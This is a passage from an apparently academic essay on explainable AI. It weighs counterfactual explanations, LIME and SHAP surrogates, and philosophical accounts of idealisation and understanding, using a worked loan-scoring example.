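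Some challenges to a decision need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination case over employers' use of personality tests. The counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test. He would also have to show that his condition caused his low score and that it did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have no such evidence.

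A counterfactual about a legitimate feature can also reveal a mistake. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him grounds to argue that the pattern does not apply to him, provided he knows enough about iron and thalassaemia to see the problem. A search algorithm could not easily have picked out this counterfactual as the useful one, because its usefulness depends on his thalassaemia, which the model has no information about.

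Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim at understanding rather than advice people can act on. Huang and Grote reply that understanding is not enough for challenging a decision. A person who would have been accepted but for their race has grounds to complain, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection and explaining the main reason would give the best understanding.

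### Limiting the lender's choice

The simplest response is to give applicants every counterfactual. This would leave the lender nothing to select, but over 100 explanations would overwhelm most applicants, and the full set might reveal much of a confidential model to competitors. The set would also include only the counterfactuals that the lender's algorithms had found. A short list is more practical. In the example where men get extra points, four counterfactuals change a single feature by the smallest sufficient amount, and all four would fit in a letter.

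A lender could also summarise many counterfactuals in one statement. Our original lender could say that the applicant is three points short, and that £10,000 of savings earns three points, £10,000 of income earns two and a year in the job earns one. This covers every possible counterfactual, but only because the score is linear. A neural network has no equally short and accurate summary. Researchers have proposed algorithms that combine counterfactuals, but Brughmans and colleagues point out that these add another step at which methods may disagree, and that nobody yet knows how much they disagree.

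Fixing the method in advance addresses the risk that a provider will choose a rule after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers publish their full procedure, including the random seeds and the amount of computation. They also want regulators in fields such as banking to agree on common standards, so that a company cannot pick whichever method suits it. This would prevent our lender from changing its distance measure to favour savings.

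It would not help Kenji, though, unless the standard also required employers to test particular features and report the result. Huang and Grote are concerned about how much work it would take to test every combination of such features, but even ten yes-or-no features would need only 1,023 runs of the model, which a computer can do easily. A harder problem is that a model may use postcode as a substitute for race. Changing only the race in someone's record would then leave the decision unchanged, and the result would be falsely reassuring.

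The remaining option is independent review. Brughmans and colleagues suggest that companies document how they chose their explanations and submit this to a third party. Bordt and colleagues think checking explanations wastes an auditor's time, and that an auditor who can query the model should test the lender's decisions directly instead. For instance, the auditor could compare approval rates for men and women in a dataset the auditor chooses. Such a test can detect the effect of a substitute for gender, such as postcode, and the lender cannot influence it by choosing a different counterfactual. However, a thorough audit is expensive, and Bordt and colleagues say more research is needed on what auditors can establish with query access alone.

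Their argument is convincing for auditors, but they go too far when they say that query access makes explanations useless. Approval rates describe groups, and as Huang and Grote note, a model can perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against an individual. Our applicant needs to know about her own case, and running the model on a man with the same income, savings and years in the job would give her a counterfactual explanation of it. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation methods, but say the important difference is that the auditor designs them, not the company. The applicant is also better protected if she or someone acting for her can choose the test.

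## Whether an explanation must be true to give understanding

The main advantage of a counterfactual explanation is that anyone who can run the model can check whether it is true. Yet scientists routinely explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure $P$ and volume $V$ to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. It assumes that molecules take up almost no space and never interact, which is not true of any real gas. The law is still roughly accurate at low pressure and high temperature, and people who learn it seem to understand gases better.

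Philosophers call a deliberate misrepresentation in a model an idealisation. If a false model can explain how gases behave, a LIME surrogate that misrepresents a neural network might still explain one of its decisions.

### Factive and non-factive understanding

On a factive account, people understand why something happened only if their explanation of it is true. Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes that vandals burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring. This person does not understand why the house burned down. Moderate factivists require only the central claims to be true. Non-factive accounts do not require truth. Catherine Elgin, for example, holds that a model need only be "true enough" for the purpose at hand.

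*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) defends a non-factive account of understanding for machine learning. It gives the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. A moderate factivist can agree, because the engineer's central claim (perhaps that a beam carried too much weight) is true, and Newton's errors are tiny at this scale. The example therefore shows only that an explanation can give understanding even if some claims other than its main one are false.

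Páez argues the point better with the example of someone who has heard only that greenhouse gases are warming the planet. This is true, but the person can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, so they know why the planet is warming without understanding it. Similarly, an applicant who knows only that savings of £20,000 would have secured the loan can't tell whether £15,000 of savings and one more year in the job would have been enough. (It would not, because the score would be 8 + 4.5 + 7 = 19.5.) A slightly inaccurate copy of the lender's formula would let them answer many more questions of this kind, so the truest explanation doesn't always give the most understanding.

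Páez accepts only some falsehoods. He compares surrogate models to a subway map, which can distort distances and tunnels but must show the right lines, stations and intersections. A surrogate should be as close to the original model as possible, and its users need to know where it is reliable.

### Fleisher's reply to the charge of rationalisation

Some critics think post-hoc explanations are like the plausible reasons people make up for something they have already done. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the algorithms that produce them "insincere-by-design". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, turns this complaint into an argument with three premises:

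1. The explanation does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. It has imperfect fidelity, so it sometimes gives a different output from the black box.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not give much understanding.

The conclusion is that post-hoc explanations do not give much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises, and says that if a simple model reproduced the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also says that a surrogate must differ meaningfully from the model it explains. These premises describe surrogates of complex models and don't hold in every case. A LIME surrogate can copy our lender's linear score exactly, and a checked counterfactual is right about the one output it describes.

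Fleisher rejects the third premise. Idealised scientific models also work differently from their targets and make inaccurate predictions, but they give understanding. He argues that LIME's surrogates resemble these models because their misrepresentations have the same benefits:

- Simplification: the ideal gas law is easier to use than more accurate equations, and a linear surrogate is easier to follow than a neural network.
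- Flagging: setting the interactions between molecules to zero signals to physicists that these make little difference. LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that had little effect on the classification.
- Focus: one model of why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This is wildly false, but it isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME sets aside the effects of large changes to the input and concentrates on small ones, which people are more likely to be able to make.

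This defeats the claim that post-hoc explanations are misguided in principle. It is less effective against the third premise as written, because a few successful idealisations would not refute a claim qualified by "probably". Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare now, and mentions the disagreement between LIME and SHAP as a reason for concern.

Flagging seems the most doubtful of the benefits. LIME can give our applicant's savings a weight of 0, even though another £10,000 in savings would have secured the loan. Physicists know when they can ignore interactions between molecules, but a loan applicant doesn't know when it is safe to ignore what the surrogate leaves out.

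*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) questions the comparison with human reasons. It argues that giving someone's reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which a black box does not have, so these methods are better understood as giving causal explanations. If that is right, "rationalisation" is a misleading name for the problem, but an explanation can still be wrong about what caused the output.

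### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem and asks how to separate successful idealisations from deceptive ones. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This idealisation attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it. The ideal gas law is also false, but its falsehoods do not distort the answers people use it to find.

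Sullivan's framework has four steps:

1. Decide what the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision or helping someone get a different one.
2. Choose a type of idealisation that suits this purpose, and justify it.
3. Turn the standards for that type into a rule, and test whether the explanation passes.
4. Check that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits.

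An idealisation fails if it falls short at any step, or if the steps do not fit together. Sullivan applies the framework on the assumption that explanation methods aim at minimalist idealisation, which may distort only the factors that made no difference to the outcome. Two possible rules for the third step are

$$\text{Map: } \; b(x) = e(x) \;\text{ for all } x \qquad\qquad \text{Elimination: } \; b(X - Y) = b(X) \;\text{ for all } Y \subset I_e$$

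Here $b$ is the black box, $e$ is the explanation model, $X$ is the full set of features and $I_e$ is the set of features that are irrelevant according to the explanation. Map requires the two models to give the same output for every input. Elimination requires the decision to stay the same when we remove features in $I_e$. Weaker versions require each rule to hold only with a probability above some threshold.

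LIME and SHAP do not pass. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly. But attacks have succeeded in hiding a model's most important feature, and Sullivan takes this as a sign that these methods do not reliably satisfy elimination.

Map is a harsh test for LIME, which is meant to match the model only near one input. Elimination suits local explanations better, but like the attribution it needs a baseline, and its result depends on the value that replaces the removed feature. Another applicant with the same income and savings as ours, but ten years in the job, scores 21 and gets the loan. Measured against the average applicant, the Shapley value of this applicant's savings is 0. If we remove savings by setting them to the average, the score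 stays at 21 and the explanation passes. If we set them to zero, the score falls to 18, the lender refuses the loan and the explanation fails.

Counterfactual methods also fail in some uses. Sullivan notes that their supporters claim counterfactuals cannot be false, but argues that they still involve idealisation, because a search has to select a few changes from the many that would work. The purpose of the selection determines whether it is acceptable. Someone trying to understand the model can raise income and hold years in the job fixed, since the model treats them as separate inputs. Advice to an applicant also needs a rough causal model, because acting on it can have side effects. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more loses those years. Sullivan cites a survey which found that most methods for giving such advice do not even aim for a rough causal model.

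Developers can also go wrong at the fourth step. They often test advice by asking whether users understand the model's decisions, when they should ask whether users find the advice feasible. Sullivan would allow a lender to leave the main reason for a refusal out of its advice, provided the lender makes clear that the advice does not explain the decision.

Sullivan's conclusions come from analysis of existing results rather than new experiments, and they depend on the assumption about minimalist idealisation. The word "idealisation" also seems slightly strained for counterfactuals, because the counterfactual on savings omits income without asserting that income was irrelevant. A falsehood arises only if the applicant infers that it was.

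### When two idealisations disagree

Disagreement is less alarming if explanations are idealised models. Chemists use both valence bond and molecular orbital models of molecules, although their assumptions are incompatible. Sullivan suggests using LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together in the same way, with each covering something the others miss. This would also make deception harder, since attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks on SHAP did affect LIME.

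The proposal still needs a rule for weighing explanations that conflict. Seeing several explanations at once can also confuse people, so Sullivan thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers and auditors. Fleisher (2023) claims only, in the abstract of a talk, that ideas about idealisation can "partially alleviate" the disagreement problem.

This defence works only if whoever gives an explanation also states what it leaves out. The table shows what our lender would have to add to each of its six explanations.

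| Explanation | What it leaves out | A false conclusion this invites |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (2, 3, 1) | How much of each feature the applicant has | Savings earned the most points |
| Gradient times input (8, 3, 6) | How other applicants compare | The applicant's income is above average |
| Shapley values (−2, 0, +4) | What a change in each feature would do | More savings would not help |
| Counterfactual on income | Side effects of earning more | A new job at £55,000 would secure the loan |
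| Counterfactual on savings | Other changes that would work | Income and years in the job do not count |
| Counterfactual on years | Future changes to the model | Waiting three years guarantees a loan |

With these additions, the six explanations are clearly compatible. But every number in them is exact. They omit things without misrepresenting the model, so even a strict factivist could accept all six. The loan example involves idealisation only if the score is nonlinear and an explanation treats it as linear.

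Suppose again that savings above £20,000 earn no extra points. As before, a least-squares line fitted to savings between 0 and £30,000 has a slope of 2.22 points per £10,000. In full, it estimates the points from savings as 0.67 + 2.22 × savings. The slope is wrong everywhere, because the true rate is 3 points below the cap and 0 above it. Two applicants use the line to work out how much they need to save:

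| Applicant | Points needed from savings | Savings needed, by the line | Savings really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £40,000, six years in job | 6 | £24,000 | £20,000 |
| Income of £35,000, six years in job | 7 | £28,500 | No amount is enough |

The first applicant would save £4,000 more than necessary but get the loan. The second would save £28,500, score 19 and be refused. So the same false line is an acceptable idealisation for one purpose but deceptive for the other.

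The gradient at savings of £10,000 is 3, which disagrees with the line but is exactly right for small changes. If the second applicant extrapolated from it, they would aim for about £23,300 and also be refused. Adding a sentence to say that savings above £20,000 earn nothing would make both explanations safe to use. A checked counterfactual avoids this mistake without the extra sentence, because the lender would run the model on the new amount and see that it still leads to a refusal.

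Some explanations differ because of errors rather than idealisations. A Shapley value that is wrong because the software used too few samples misrepresents the model, as an idealisation does, but nobody chose the error and it doesn't make anything easier to understand.

### Usefulness and its limits

Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, doubts that surrogates are minimalist idealisations. He discusses very simple surrogates, such as short checklists, that describe a whole model. A model often has many equally accurate surrogates of this kind that use different features. Páez argues that a factor either made a difference in a given context or did not, so these surrogates cannot all be minimal lists of the factors that made a difference.

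This is too strict, because a result can have more than one correct explanation. In the earlier rule with three inputs, $a$ and $b$ together guarantee a positive result, and so do $a$ and $c$. Both sets are minimal, and both descriptions are correct.

Páez instead proposes treating surrogates as tools and judging them by whether people can use them to reason about the original model and get what they need from it. One of his examples is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only age and previous failures to appear in court, and performed about as well as random forests trained on 64 features. This performance makes the checklist useful to judges, but does not show that the random forests ignored the other 62 features.

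On this account, the surrogate can be false, but people must still reach correct conclusions about the model. For our applicant, the important conclusions are mostly counterfactuals, such as whether savings of £20,000 would be enough. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) reaches a similar position through constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory need not be literally true but must be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits what people can observe. People can observe a black box's outputs for inputs they choose. A checked counterfactual is one such observation, so any adequate theory of the model must agree with it.

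Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept that a false explanation can still have value, but they argue that even a perfect one can show only so much about the world. Researchers often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts. A model is reliable if its predictions match real outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither property shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from established theory or experiments.

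The limit applies to both attributions and counterfactuals. Even if our lender's model predicted repayment perfectly, it might award points for savings only because careful people tend to have them.
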